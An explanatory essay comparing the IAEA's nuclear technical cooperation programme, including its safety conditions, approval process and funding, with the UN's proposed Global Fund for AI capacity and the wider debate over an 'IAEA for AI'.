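# Does nuclear technical cooperation offer a model for funding AI capacity?

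## What are nuclear technical cooperation and AI capacity funding?

Nuclear technical cooperation is the programme through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, gives its member states training, expert advice and equipment for peaceful uses of nuclear science. The programme is more than sixty years old, and much of it concerns cancer treatment, crops and water rather than nuclear power. A government that accepts the help also agrees to apply the IAEA's safety standards for protecting people and the environment from radiation.

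AI capacity funding is public or pooled money that helps countries get the skills, data, computing power, models and institutions they need to use artificial intelligence. Development banks, governments and foundations already provide some. In July 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed adding a voluntary Global Fund for AI, aimed first at the countries with the least AI capacity. Some people argue that this fund should copy the IAEA by pairing access to AI with a duty to use it safely.

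### What the IAEA supplies

The IAEA says the programme covers health and nutrition, food and agriculture, water, environmental protection, energy planning and industrial uses of radiation, as well as support for countries that are new to nuclear power. A fellowship places a doctor, physicist or technician in a foreign hospital or laboratory for training, while an expert mission sends a specialist to advise in the recipient country. The Agency also runs courses and workshops, and buys and ships equipment, including radiation sources, which are radioactive materials or machines that emit ionising radiation. Hospitals use these sources to kill tumour cells, agricultural services use them to sterilise insect pests or breed new crop varieties by mutation, and factories use them to inspect welds and sterilise medical supplies.

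Every member state may apply, though in practice most of the work goes to poorer ones. The IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the Agency's work between annual conferences, adopted the programme's rules in the *Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979). Under those rules, the requesting government defines the help it wants, and the Agency gives that help only to or through governments. A university or clinic that wants a machine therefore has to persuade its own ministry first.

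### A radiotherapy unit, from request to delivery

Suppose a country wants to open its first public radiotherapy unit. Radiotherapy treats cancer with radiation, either from a machine outside the body or from a small source that doctors place in or beside the tumour. The unit needs a shielded building, trained staff, expensive equipment and a regulator who understands all three, so setting it up draws on most of what the programme offers.

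To request support, a government first sets out its priorities in a medium-term plan called a Country Programme Framework, then submits project concepts and a programme note through an online platform. For the 2028–2029 cycle, the IAEA invited submissions on 16 February 2026 and set a deadline of 31 May. It advised governments to use their allocation from the previous cycle as the reference budget for new national projects, allowing for continuing projects. The radiotherapy unit therefore competes with the same country's crop or groundwater projects for a sum that is roughly known in advance.

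The IAEA's *Welcome to the Preparation of the 2026-2027 TC Programme*, a web page for project teams, describes the next step, project design. The national institution, the country's liaison officer and Agency staff design the project together, using what development agencies call the logical framework approach. They write down the result they want, the outputs that should produce it, and the activities and money those outputs need, so that anyone can check one against another. They also add a workplan and a budget, and the secretariat comments on every draft.

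Radiotherapy also requires planning a site. The IAEA advises planners to look at flood lines, ground conditions, electricity supply and fire services. It lists legal matters to settle, including the right to the land and the country's regulatory arrangements for radiation safety.

Projects can stall over those regulatory arrangements. Countries that receive assistance record them in the IAEA's *Radiation Safety Information Management System (RASIMS)*, an online database. The entries cover the national regulator, training, the transport of radioactive material, and the protection of workers, patients and the public. A related system covers emergencies. National officials enter the information, a national coordinator endorses it, and an IAEA technical officer reviews it. Agency staff consult the record while they develop, approve and carry out a project. The aim is to ensure that the country's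 arrangements meet IAEA standards before anyone buys a radiation source.

According to Energy Jobline's *New Member State The Gambia Lays Foundations to Safely Introduce Public Radiotherapy* (2026), radiation safety experts assessed the regulatory capacity of The Gambia, a recent IAEA member, while its new radiotherapy facility was still in preparation. Jovica Bosnjak, an IAEA specialist in radiation safety infrastructure, explained that a country needs a fully functional regulator to protect workers, patients and the public.

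The Board of Governors then approves the programme. Under the 1979 rules, the programme ran on an annual calendar. A government filed a detailed request by 31 December, a committee of the Board reviewed it late the following year, and work could begin the January after that. The programme now runs in two-year cycles. A country that files its note at the May 2026 deadline waits nineteen months for the 2028–2029 cycle to open.

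After the Board approves the project, fellows go abroad to train, experts come to advise, and a freight company under contract to the Agency ships the equipment. The IAEA's *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance*, a standard contract between the Agency and each recipient, sets the terms on which the government takes delivery. Ownership passes to the government when the goods leave customs at the port of entry, and the government is then solely responsible for their use, maintenance, storage and disposal. Disposing of a radioactive source is a serious responsibility because the source stays dangerous long after it has become too weak to treat patients. The project team reports on progress every year and finishes with a self-evaluation, which Agency staff use when they plan later projects.

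### Where the safety duty comes from

States can generally choose whether to adopt IAEA safety standards, but a state that takes the Agency's help must apply them to whatever it does with that help. This duty comes from the Agency's founding treaty, its Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956.

Article III of the IAEA's Statute authorises the Agency to set standards for protecting health and reducing danger to life and property, and to apply them to any operation that uses the Agency's materials, services, equipment, facilities or information. The Agency can apply the standards to a state's other atomic energy activities only if the state asks. The same article forbids the Agency to attach political, economic, military or other conditions to its assistance if they are incompatible with the Statute. Safety requirements are allowed because the Statute, which the recipient ratified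 when it joined, provides for them.

Article XI covers project approval. A member explains the purpose and extent of its project, and the Agency may send qualified people to examine the plan. Before approving it, the Board must consider whether the project is useful and feasible, whether the country has the staff and funds to carry it out, and whether its proposed health and safety standards for handling materials and running facilities are adequate. It must also consider the special needs of poorer regions. Safety is one of seven items on the Board's list, and each requires only "due consideration", so governors can weigh a weak safety plan against a pressing need.

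Article XII gives recipients less discretion. For any Agency project, the Agency may, to the extent relevant, check the design of specialised equipment and facilities against health and safety standards, require the recipient to observe the measures it prescribes, call for progress reports and send inspectors. If a recipient fails to comply and does not correct the failure within a reasonable time, the Agency may suspend or end its assistance and withdraw materials and equipment. Only physical things can be withdrawn, so the Agency cannot take back a fellowship once the fellow has gone home.

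In *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960), the IAEA turned these articles into a procedure. A state that wanted help described the operation and could propose safety standards for it. The Agency decided whether the operation was hazardous enough to need standards, with exemptions for very small quantities and exposures. The state could keep its own rules if the Agency found them as effective as the Agency's. After that, the state reported once a year on excessive exposures and radioactive waste, and had to notify the Agency of a major incident within 48 hours.

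The 1960 text gave the Agency modest inspection powers. The Agency could make at most two routine inspections a year, and only of operations above a set level of hazard, though it could also inspect after a major incident or on the Board's instructions. The state was responsible for safety measures, and the Agency accepted no liability. The IAEA replaced this text with a revised version in April 1976, and the supplementary agreement refers to the revision.

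The 1979 guiding principles (INFCIRC/267) extend the requirement to the whole programme by applying Agency safety standards, where relevant, to operations that use technical assistance. The standards apply whoever pays, even when the Agency is only an intermediary for another state or organisation. The principles also require the recipient government to sign an agreement before any help arrives.

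Article II of that short agreement commits the government to apply the Agency's safety standards to the operations that use the assistance, both as they stand and "as they may be revised from time to time". When the Agency tightens a standard, every recipient must therefore meet the new version, without negotiating a new agreement. The IAEA (2024) counted 146 states with such agreements in November 2024. The United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, which are mainly donors to the programme, are not among them.

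It is hard for outsiders to judge how strictly the Agency enforces these terms. Recipients supply the information in RASIMS, and the IAEA reviews it. Users see only their own country's entries, so outsiders cannot count the radiation sources that the Agency delayed or refused because a country lacked a working regulator. The written condition is clear and the sanctions are serious, but in practice it probably serves less as a threat than as a checklist that Agency staff and national officials work through together, with training and advice available for the items that fall short.

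### Safety and safeguards

People who compare AI with nuclear technology often confuse safety with safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safety concerns accidents and exposure, such as a leaking source, a wrong dose, or a technician working without a monitor. The Statute can be confusing on this point because Article XII is headed "Agency safeguards" but also gives inspectors the job of checking health and safety measures. The supplementary agreement separates the two, with safety in Article II and peaceful use in Article III.

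Every recipient promises to use the assistance only for peaceful purposes, but the annex to the 1979 principles requires safeguards only when the assistance makes a "substantial contribution" to a project in one of four sensitive areas: enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel, producing heavy water, and handling plutonium. The Board could find no precise threshold for "substantial", so it left officials to judge each case by the information and equipment involved and the size of the project. A country whose safeguards agreement already covers the activity doesn't need another, and most countries have such agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

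The annex also exempts the use of freely available information, such as journal articles and conference proceedings, from safeguards. The IAEA accepted decades ago that it could not supervise how people use published knowledge. Training courses and fellowships are normally exempt too.

The radiotherapy unit's cobalt source can badly injure a patient or a technician, and the safety standards apply to it in full. Nobody can make a nuclear explosive from it, and it falls under none of the four sensitive areas, so the assistance brings no new safeguards. The agreement covers theft separately, under physical protection. A project on plutonium fuel would bring in both the safety standards and safeguards.

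### Who pays for the programme

Voluntary contributions pay for most of the IAEA's technical cooperation. The Technical Cooperation Fund has an annual target, and each member state has an indicative share of it. The target for 2024 was €96 million. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) puts payments at €91.2 million, or 95% of the target. Of the 177 member states that had a share, 111 paid it in full or more, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing.

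The 50 states out of 177 that paid nothing had shares adding up to less than 4% of the target, and Spain's share alone was more than half of that. Many of the others had shares of a few thousand euros, and the smallest share was €960. Some poor countries paid well over their shares. Cameroon paid more than five times its share, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo paid nearly as large a multiple. The United States, which had a share of 25%, and China, which had almost 15%, together with Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France, supplied about 64% of everything paid into the Fund.

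Voluntary funding has been steady. Between 2015 and 2024 the target rose from €69.8 million to €96 million, and payments never fell below 92% of it. The Agency publishes a table of each state's share and what it paid, which may help keep payments up. The guiding principles don't make eligibility depend on payment. The Gambia was one of the fifty in 2024, with a share of €960.

Donors gave a further €34.1 million outside the Fund in 2024, and other income brought in €9.8 million, part of it from charges that recipients pay towards their own national projects. Including the Fund and a little in-kind support, the programme had €135.4 million available that year. The total over the ten years from 2015 was €1.11 billion.

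### Where the Global Fund for AI comes from

The AI proposal is much newer. In September 2024 the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts Guterres had convened, recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The same month the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and in it asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options. He replied with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report to the Assembly dated 2 July and often cited as A/79/966.

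A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A developer can instead keep the parameters private and sell access to the model as a service. Guterres does not expect the poorest countries to build frontier models. He points out that building a model from scratch is costly and that off-the-shelf proprietary models often carry substantial licence fees, and he favours open-source and shared models that local developers can adapt. For the countries the fund would serve first, then, AI capacity mostly means being able to choose, run and adjust a model that somebody else has trained.

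The United Nations sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, without assigning any country to one by name:

| Tier | Name | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI nascent | Usually no national AI strategy, or none with a clear plan behind it; unreliable electricity and internet; very few specialists |
| 1 | AI experimenters | Often a strategy; basic computing in universities or government institutions; first pilots in health, education or farming |
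| 2 | AI ready | National data centres or computing clusters; a strategy in progress; start-ups beginning to appear |
| 3 | AI-enabled | Wide use of AI in public services and business; stable electricity and internet; working rules for data |
| 4 | AI developers | Large models trained at home; advanced research; substantial domestic computing capacity |

The tiers matter because each attracts different funders. Private investors finance tier 4 but see too little return in tiers 0 and 1, where Guterres expects domestic revenue, philanthropy and aid to cover the cost. Development banks and patient investors can share the cost of the tiers in between. Many countries also lack a basic plan. According to figures from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

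The fund would aim to bring tier 0 countries up to what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This is a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models, together with a national AI strategy and participation in international cooperation. He expects the package to be similar in size across countries, at least at first. A country that has it could test AI in public services, collect data in its own languages, keep some of its graduates from leaving, and send informed representatives to international negotiations. It could also write better laws, since its legislators and regulators would have some experience of the technology. A national AI centre would coordinate these elements, manage shared computing resources and lead the training.

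A summit on AI in Africa had already resolved in early 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund, and the European Union had launched €200 billion of investment in AI and related initiatives. Guterres was cautious about these figures because several announcements came without a clear source of money. Most of the funds also serve only one country or region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

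### Size, control and disbursement

Guterres suggested an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, which he estimated would be enough to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. He has since set the target at $3 billion. Even the lower figure is close to what the IAEA's technical cooperation programme had available in the decade to 2024. Spread over two to four years, the range comes to between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year, compared with the €135 million the programme had in 2024. The AI fund would also be temporary, with goals, benchmarks and an exit strategy, whereas technical cooperation is a permanent function of the Agency.

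An administrative agent would hold the money. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipient representatives and other parties would direct operations, and independent technical panels would assess proposals. A separate advisory group would let smaller donors and civil society give their views, and Guterres wanted it to work without giving undue weight to commercial interests. Contributions and decisions would be public. The IAEA's Board acts under a treaty that names safety as a ground for examining projects, whereas the fund's committee would examine them on whatever grounds its founders set.

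The fund would pay countries through one of two kinds of grant. Under ordinary grants, a country submits a proposal with goals, activities and a budget, and then receives money it can plan around. Under performance-based grants, the fund releases money as the country reaches milestones agreed in advance, a method Guterres borrows from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. He also wants a platform where funders would coordinate their plans, and a scheme to match countries with gifts in kind, such as computing credits or training courses. Companies might offer services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and talent. Such donations also help companies sell their services, and a recipient would want to know what happens when the credits run out.

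The sources of these billions are less settled. Governments and philanthropies would provide the core, according to their capacity. Unlike the Technical Cooperation Fund, the proposal has no scale of shares, so no table could show who had paid in full. Guterres adds newer ideas: bonds against future donor pledges, debt relief in return for spending on AI, and small donations from digital asset exchanges. He also suggests that a group of large technology platforms might give between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of such transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. His precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. Governments imposed that charge on passengers, whereas the platforms could decline to contribute.

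The July 2025 document sets out options for the General Assembly to consider. It contains no pledges and names no donor to the fund. Until governments create the fund and somebody pays into it, nuclear technical cooperation, which has decades of accounts, can only be compared with a proposal.

### What the proposal provides for safety testing

AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves and whether its protections hold. It would be the natural counterpart to the checks made before a radiation source is provided, but the Secretary-General's proposal does not provide for it. The proposal uses the word "evaluation" several times, but in the development agencies' sense of a review of whether funded activities achieved their aims. An annual public report would cover changes in AI capability and use, and their effects on development.

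Guterres comes closest to discussing model safety when he defines minimum capacity, which includes the policy and technical conditions for "impactful and safe experimentation with AI". He does not explain what would make an experiment safe or who would check. He also advises governments to work out which safeguards they need in sectors such as health and energy, but by safeguards he means protective measures in general. He gives more attention to human rights, privacy and discrimination, which he expects national legal frameworks to address as countries advance through the tiers. Those are real protections, but they leave open whether anyone tests a model before a ministry uses it.

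An IAEA recipient undertakes to apply standards that the Agency has already written. A recipient of the AI fund would instead gain enough expertise to help write international AI standards, many of which do not yet exist, and would not promise to apply them. Gifts in kind would go out in line with "shared normative commitments", which Guterres does not list. That phrase could one day support a safety condition, meaning a safety requirement that a recipient must meet to receive assistance.

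The performance-based grants are the more practical place to add new conditions, because the money already depends on results and someone has to choose them. Guterres suggests milestones for the related scheme of debt relief, such as a minimum of computing infrastructure, a set number of trained professionals, or a national strategy by a certain date. Donors and recipients could add a working regulator, or a test of each model before it goes into public service, to that list without changing how the fund pays out.

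## Which part of the IAEA do people have in mind when they compare AI with nuclear technology?

Most people who call for "an IAEA for AI" have in mind international inspectors who would check the most powerful AI systems, much as IAEA inspectors account for uranium. They seldom mention technical cooperation, such as radiotherapy units or fellowships. Others want the new body to write safety standards or do research. A smaller group wants it to share the technology's benefits with countries that accept certain rules. Benefit sharing is the closest of these ideas to nuclear technical cooperation, so an argument against an AI inspectorate may not apply to a fund for AI capacity.

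### What each version would do

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes how inspection would work. The agency he describes would have access to the supply chain for computing chips, so it would know where the largest data centres are. Inspectors would check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody was smuggling out a model's trained parameters. They would also audit the AI systems there against agreed safety and security standards. States would have to regard the staff as expert and neutral.

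Brundage thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear supplies because there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and one ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, while there are nine nuclear powers. He also sees limits to monitoring. Bombs were falling on Iran as he wrote, even though hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings about the country. He adds that inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres but would find the top thousand much harder.

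The countries that the Global Fund for AI would help first have no data centre close to qualifying for that list. Inspectors of this kind would work mostly in the United States and China, not in the countries where the fund would spend its money. Together, the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024).

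A standard-setting body would write common rules for testing and securing AI models, and could leave enforcement to national regulators. A research body would bring together scientists from many countries, and some proposals for one follow the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, instead of the IAEA.

The assistance version of the comparison appears in a few of the works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University (2025). O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA. Under the plan, participating states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict supplies of essential inputs to states that stayed out. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", modelled on the Non-Proliferation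 Treaty, which would combine a limited spread of advanced AI with rules on its use and a share of the benefits. Both plans use assistance to win support for limits on who gets the most advanced technology. A country that receives a radiotherapy unit accepts a much smaller condition, which is to meet safety standards for the project itself.

### From Altman's testimony to the 2026 General Assembly

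*Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, recounts how Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the successful creation of the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. The same year, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, which Hatz gives as an example of a proposal for an international oversight body similar to the IAEA. Guterres also proposed an equivalent of the IAEA, and Klyman and Piliero describe the proposed body's purpose as promoting the safe use of AI. They also report that Altman suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has a very different job from the IAEA because it oversees nuclear plants inside the United States.

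By September 2026 heads of government were making similar requests. On 16 September Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, called for the world to regulate AI like nuclear weapons. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement on the technology's future.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) followed on 21 September, with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The text does not mention the IAEA, though the Agency performs the first two functions. Separately, the signatories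 wanted countries in every region to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". That is close to technical cooperation, but they did not make access depend on any safety duty.

The next day, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron said every region should develop its own computing power and models and be able to audit the systems it uses. President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

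On 23 September the heads of several AI companies addressed the Security Council. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked states to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing them. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment with the dawn of the atomic age. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any new global governance structure but said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of AI. The IAEA's founders tied access to safety rules, whereas Kratsios was offering access without an international body to write them.

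Campaigners and scientists mostly asked for controls on AI. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls for capacity-building in *Statement* (2026) but demanded national licensing and legal liability for AI companies. In October, *Cientistas pedem órgão global para fiscalizar sistemas de IA avançada* (Antonelli, 2026) reported that about 400 scientists wanted an international safety body to inspect advanced AI and isolate models from the internet. The Russian political scientist Vadim Kozyulin, in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), thought an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because verification would be practically impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the large number of users and the speed at which the technology spreads.

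Guterres compared AI with nuclear technology again on 24 November. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said that nuclear energy, aviation and medicine had earned trust because the world held their makers to account. This time he was comparing AI with a regulated industry, and he wanted common methods for evaluating and verifying risks.

### What scholars have compared

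Hatz looked for English-language works that linked AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control", "IAEA", "CERN" and "atoms for peace". She searched two academic databases, preprints and the wider web, then checked the reference lists of the works she chose. She ended up with 43 works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She left out those that barely engaged with nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI weapons.

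She sorts the 43 into four problem areas. One covers the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war. The best known of these attempts was the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have handed all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance, and they expect rivals to react the same way to AI proposals that favour one country.

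The second area is international security and strategy, where Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the doctrine of mutual assured destruction to AI. They argue that states might not seek dominance if rivals could attack their AI infrastructure. The IAEA comes up most in the third area, international institutions and agreements, and Hatz cites ten works that discuss it as a model. The last area is domestic safety regulation, where writers draw lessons from nuclear power about risk thresholds, liability and accident reporting.

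The works on institutions raise five common objections to the IAEA model:

- The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.
- Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, because it is intangible, widely spread and constantly changing.
- AI develops faster than institutions can respond.
- Private companies and other non-state actors play a much larger part in AI.
- Governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear weapon does.

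Many of these writers advise against copying any single institution. Some expect several overlapping bodies to govern AI instead.

Most of this literature is about weapons, rivalry and inspection. None of Hatz's four areas is assistance, and her chapter never mentions the Technical Cooperation Fund. Her example search terms don't include "technical cooperation", but a work on the Agency's aid programme would almost certainly contain "IAEA", so her search probably didn't miss much on the subject. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six governance arrangements and likewise classes the IAEA model as "treaty-based inspection". Individual works may have more on aid than Hatz's summary suggests.

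The research on domestic regulation, which Hatz calls quite optimistic, is a partial exception because it deals with safety rather than weapons. Wasil and colleagues, for example, want AI developers to show that they keep certain risks below preset thresholds, as nuclear operators must. Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China is also relevant because it concerns one country helping another to be safer. He finds that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

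### Where the objections reach assistance

Of the problems with nuclear inspection, enforcement applies least to funding AI capacity. Inspectors struggle most with governments that hide what they are doing, but a government that applies for a grant wants officials to look at its project, and the funder can stop paying.

A funder also has less software to monitor, because it needs to examine only the systems it pays for. But if the recipient can download a similar model without asking anyone, those checks won't cover it.

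Disagreement about the dangers of AI would obstruct a treaty between rivals more than it would obstruct a grant agreement. A donor and a health ministry can agree to test a diagnostic model before doctors use it, even if they disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction.

The speed of AI development and the private ownership of AI models are as much a problem for assistance as for inspection. A training course can go out of date as easily as an inspection manual, and a ministry's promise to run a model safely gives less assurance if a foreign company can change the model.

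### How far an imperfect analogy can go

Klyman and Piliero argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them, and that copying nuclear policy will not prevent the most dangerous uses of AI. One of the main differences, they say, is that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, whereas the same AI model could help a scientist design a drug or a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

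Röhrlich disputes that kind of contrast. Most nuclear proliferation crises, she writes, were disagreements about where the line was, and governments settled those disagreements through long political, legal and technical negotiation. The people who built the nuclear order were as unsure about the future of nuclear energy as officials now are about AI, and several believed they could not stop the bomb from spreading. Some of the apparent difference between the two technologies therefore comes from comparing a nuclear order that took decades to build with an AI order that governments have barely started building.

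Hatz defends the analogy on broader grounds. She argues that nuclear history offers concepts for describing competition between states and examples of failures to avoid. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once made equally ambitious ones about nuclear technology. These uses don't require the two technologies to be very similar, and working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. But Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires a much closer match. Copying the IAEA's safety condition into a fund for AI capacity would be a direct transfer, so it would have to meet that stricter test.

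Röhrlich is wary of such transfers because history "does not provide blueprints". States adopted the nuclear instruments they could agree on rather than the most fool-proof ones available, so people who later admire those instruments may mistake a compromise for a good design. Nuclear history is also a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out in one of the works Hatz reviews. Nobody can test whether hospitals would have been less safe over the past seventy years without the safety condition.

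### When a precedent transfers

A precedent applies to a new case when the conditions that made it work also hold there, not merely when the two cases look alike. Klyman and Piliero list ten features that nuclear weapons and AI share, among them catastrophic risk, military uses and great-power rivalry, but most have no bearing on whether a training course for regulators in The Gambia would help. Some differences matter just as little. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, which is a serious problem for inspectors but not much of one for a funder that supplies the chips itself.

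Technical cooperation works by exchanging help for a promise to apply safety standards. Five conditions support that exchange. If one is missing for AI, something else might replace it. If nothing does, only the parts of the programme that relied on that condition should fail.

1. States control the technology. A government can license a hospital's radiation source or close the unit, so its signature has force over the people who use the equipment.
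2. The giver can withhold something scarce. A poor country can't easily get a radiotherapy machine and the staff to run it from somewhere else, so it has a reason to get its regulator working first.
3. Both sides gain from a political exchange. Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology while preventing the spread of weapons. Röhrlich adds that he also wanted to legitimise nuclear development and shape the new world order. Recipients wanted the technology, and the donors had reasons of their own to pay for it.
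4. The technology changes slowly. What a fellow learns abroad must still fit the machine that arrives long after the government asked for it. Klyman and Piliero count rapid change among the features that AI and nuclear weapons share, but this condition concerns hospital and farm equipment, not warheads.
5. Safety can be measured. Radiation dose is a physical quantity, with instruments to record it and limits to compare it against. An IAEA officer in Vienna and a technician in a new clinic can look at the same reading and agree on whether it is too high.

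## What changes when private firms, rather than states, hold the technology?

Nuclear technical cooperation depends on governments at every step, from the request for a radiotherapy unit to the power to close it. With AI, a company in another country usually controls the technology, and that company owes the recipient only what their customer contract requires.

### From export licence to terms of use

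Three public bodies are involved before a hospital treats anyone with a cobalt source. The exporting country's regulator licenses the manufacturer to ship it, the IAEA agrees terms with the recipient government, and that government's regulator licenses the hospital. Under the IAEA's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* (2004), the exporting state should satisfy itself before allowing a shipment, as far as it can, that the buyer has a licence and that the buyer's country has the staff and rules to manage the source. The code isn't legally binding, but it gives the exporting country's regulator a reason to ask about these conditions.

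A health ministry that wants to use a frontier model usually just opens an account. The company that trained the model keeps its weights (the trained parameters) on servers the company owns or rents. The company decides which countries to serve, which uses to forbid, and which outsiders may test the model more closely than an ordinary customer can.

| Step | Radiation source | Frontier model sold as a service |
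|---|---|---|
| Export | The supplier's government licenses the shipment | The company chooses its countries and customers |
| Terms | The IAEA and the recipient government sign an agreement | The customer accepts the company's terms of use |
| Use | The recipient's regulator licenses the hospital | The company sets the permitted uses, and national law may add others |
| After delivery | The recipient owns the source | The company still owns the model and can change it |
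| Inspection | The regulator visits and takes measurements | The company decides how far outsiders may look |

Companies already make decisions that resemble export licensing. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The decision may well have been sensible, but a government left out had no treaty under which to appeal.

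### What a donor can give

The IAEA buys radiotherapy machines and donates them to hospitals. Money is enough because manufacturers sell the machines outright, and a hospital keeps its machine after the funding ends. A company that keeps its model's weights private sells only access to the model, by the month or by the amount of text processed. If a donor pays for a ministry's access, the ministry loses the model when the payments stop.

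Few donor governments could do better by turning to domestic companies. *UN's first global AI science panel* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. Japan and Germany, both large contributors to the Technical Cooperation Fund, would mostly be buying from foreign companies on a recipient's behalf. The United States has leading AI companies, but its government doesn't own their models, so its offer to share the benefits of AI with allies depends on what those companies agree to supply.

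Private firms also spend far more on AI than a fund could be expected to raise. In a Geneva speech published by the United Nations as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres put the previous year's private investment in AI infrastructure at almost half a trillion dollars. He called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. His $3 billion target for the Global Fund for AI is about 0.6% of that year's private investment.

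Donors can still provide computers, data in local languages, reliable electricity and trained people, all of which stay in the country. Open-weight models also avoid the company's control, though they weaken the funder's control too. Donors can't give a privately held frontier model outright, so a fund could promise only a subscription to one.

### What a regulator can see

A radiation inspector can use a dosimeter to measure the dose in a treatment room without the manufacturer's permission. But a regulator judging an AI model that runs on a company's servers starts with the same access as any customer, who can send the model inputs and study its outputs.

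If a ministry wants to use a model to read chest X-rays, its regulator can test the company's service on a few thousand local X-rays with known diagnoses and count the mistakes. The results may be more useful to the ministry than the company's own tests, which probably used images from other hospitals and patients.

A regulator's test results describe the model only on the day of the test, because the company can later replace the model under the same product name, adjust its filters or rewrite the standing instructions that shape its answers. The regulator also can't see what the company's internal tests found, what data went into the model, or how it has behaved for other customers. Some tests may break the terms of use, since a regulator's attempts to provoke dangerous output look much like a criminal's.

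A purchase contract could deal with part of this. The company could promise to keep one version running for a fixed period, give notice before changing it, let the regulator test it without the usual filters, and provide a summary of its safety results. A small ministry is unlikely to get such terms alone, but a fund buying for thirty ministries might, which is probably the best argument for pooling the money. Even then, the regulator's access would last only as long as the contract, whereas in a country receiving IAEA assistance, national law gives the regulator authority over the hospital.

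### When the donors are also the suppliers

Technology companies could give the fund money and services, so if the fund had a safety condition, it would have to test its own donors' products.

Suppose a company donates $100 million in credits, and the fund's evaluators find that its model gives unsafe advice on drug doses in Hausa. The steering committee could not reject the model without giving up the credits, and the ministries that had planned around them might be the first to complain. This pressure could lead the fund to make its test a little easier, even if everyone acted in good faith. The credits would also affect what the fund buys, because they would make a rival product look expensive even if it would cost less once the credits ran out.

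Nuclear assistance also involves commercial interests. The United States, Russia and France all contribute to the Technical Cooperation Fund and have companies that sell reactors, and the IAEA's Statute makes the Agency responsible for promoting nuclear technology as well as making it safe. But states pay into a common fund, and most of the 35 governments on the IAEA's Board of Governors have no reactor industry, whereas credits donated by an AI company can be spent only on that company's products.

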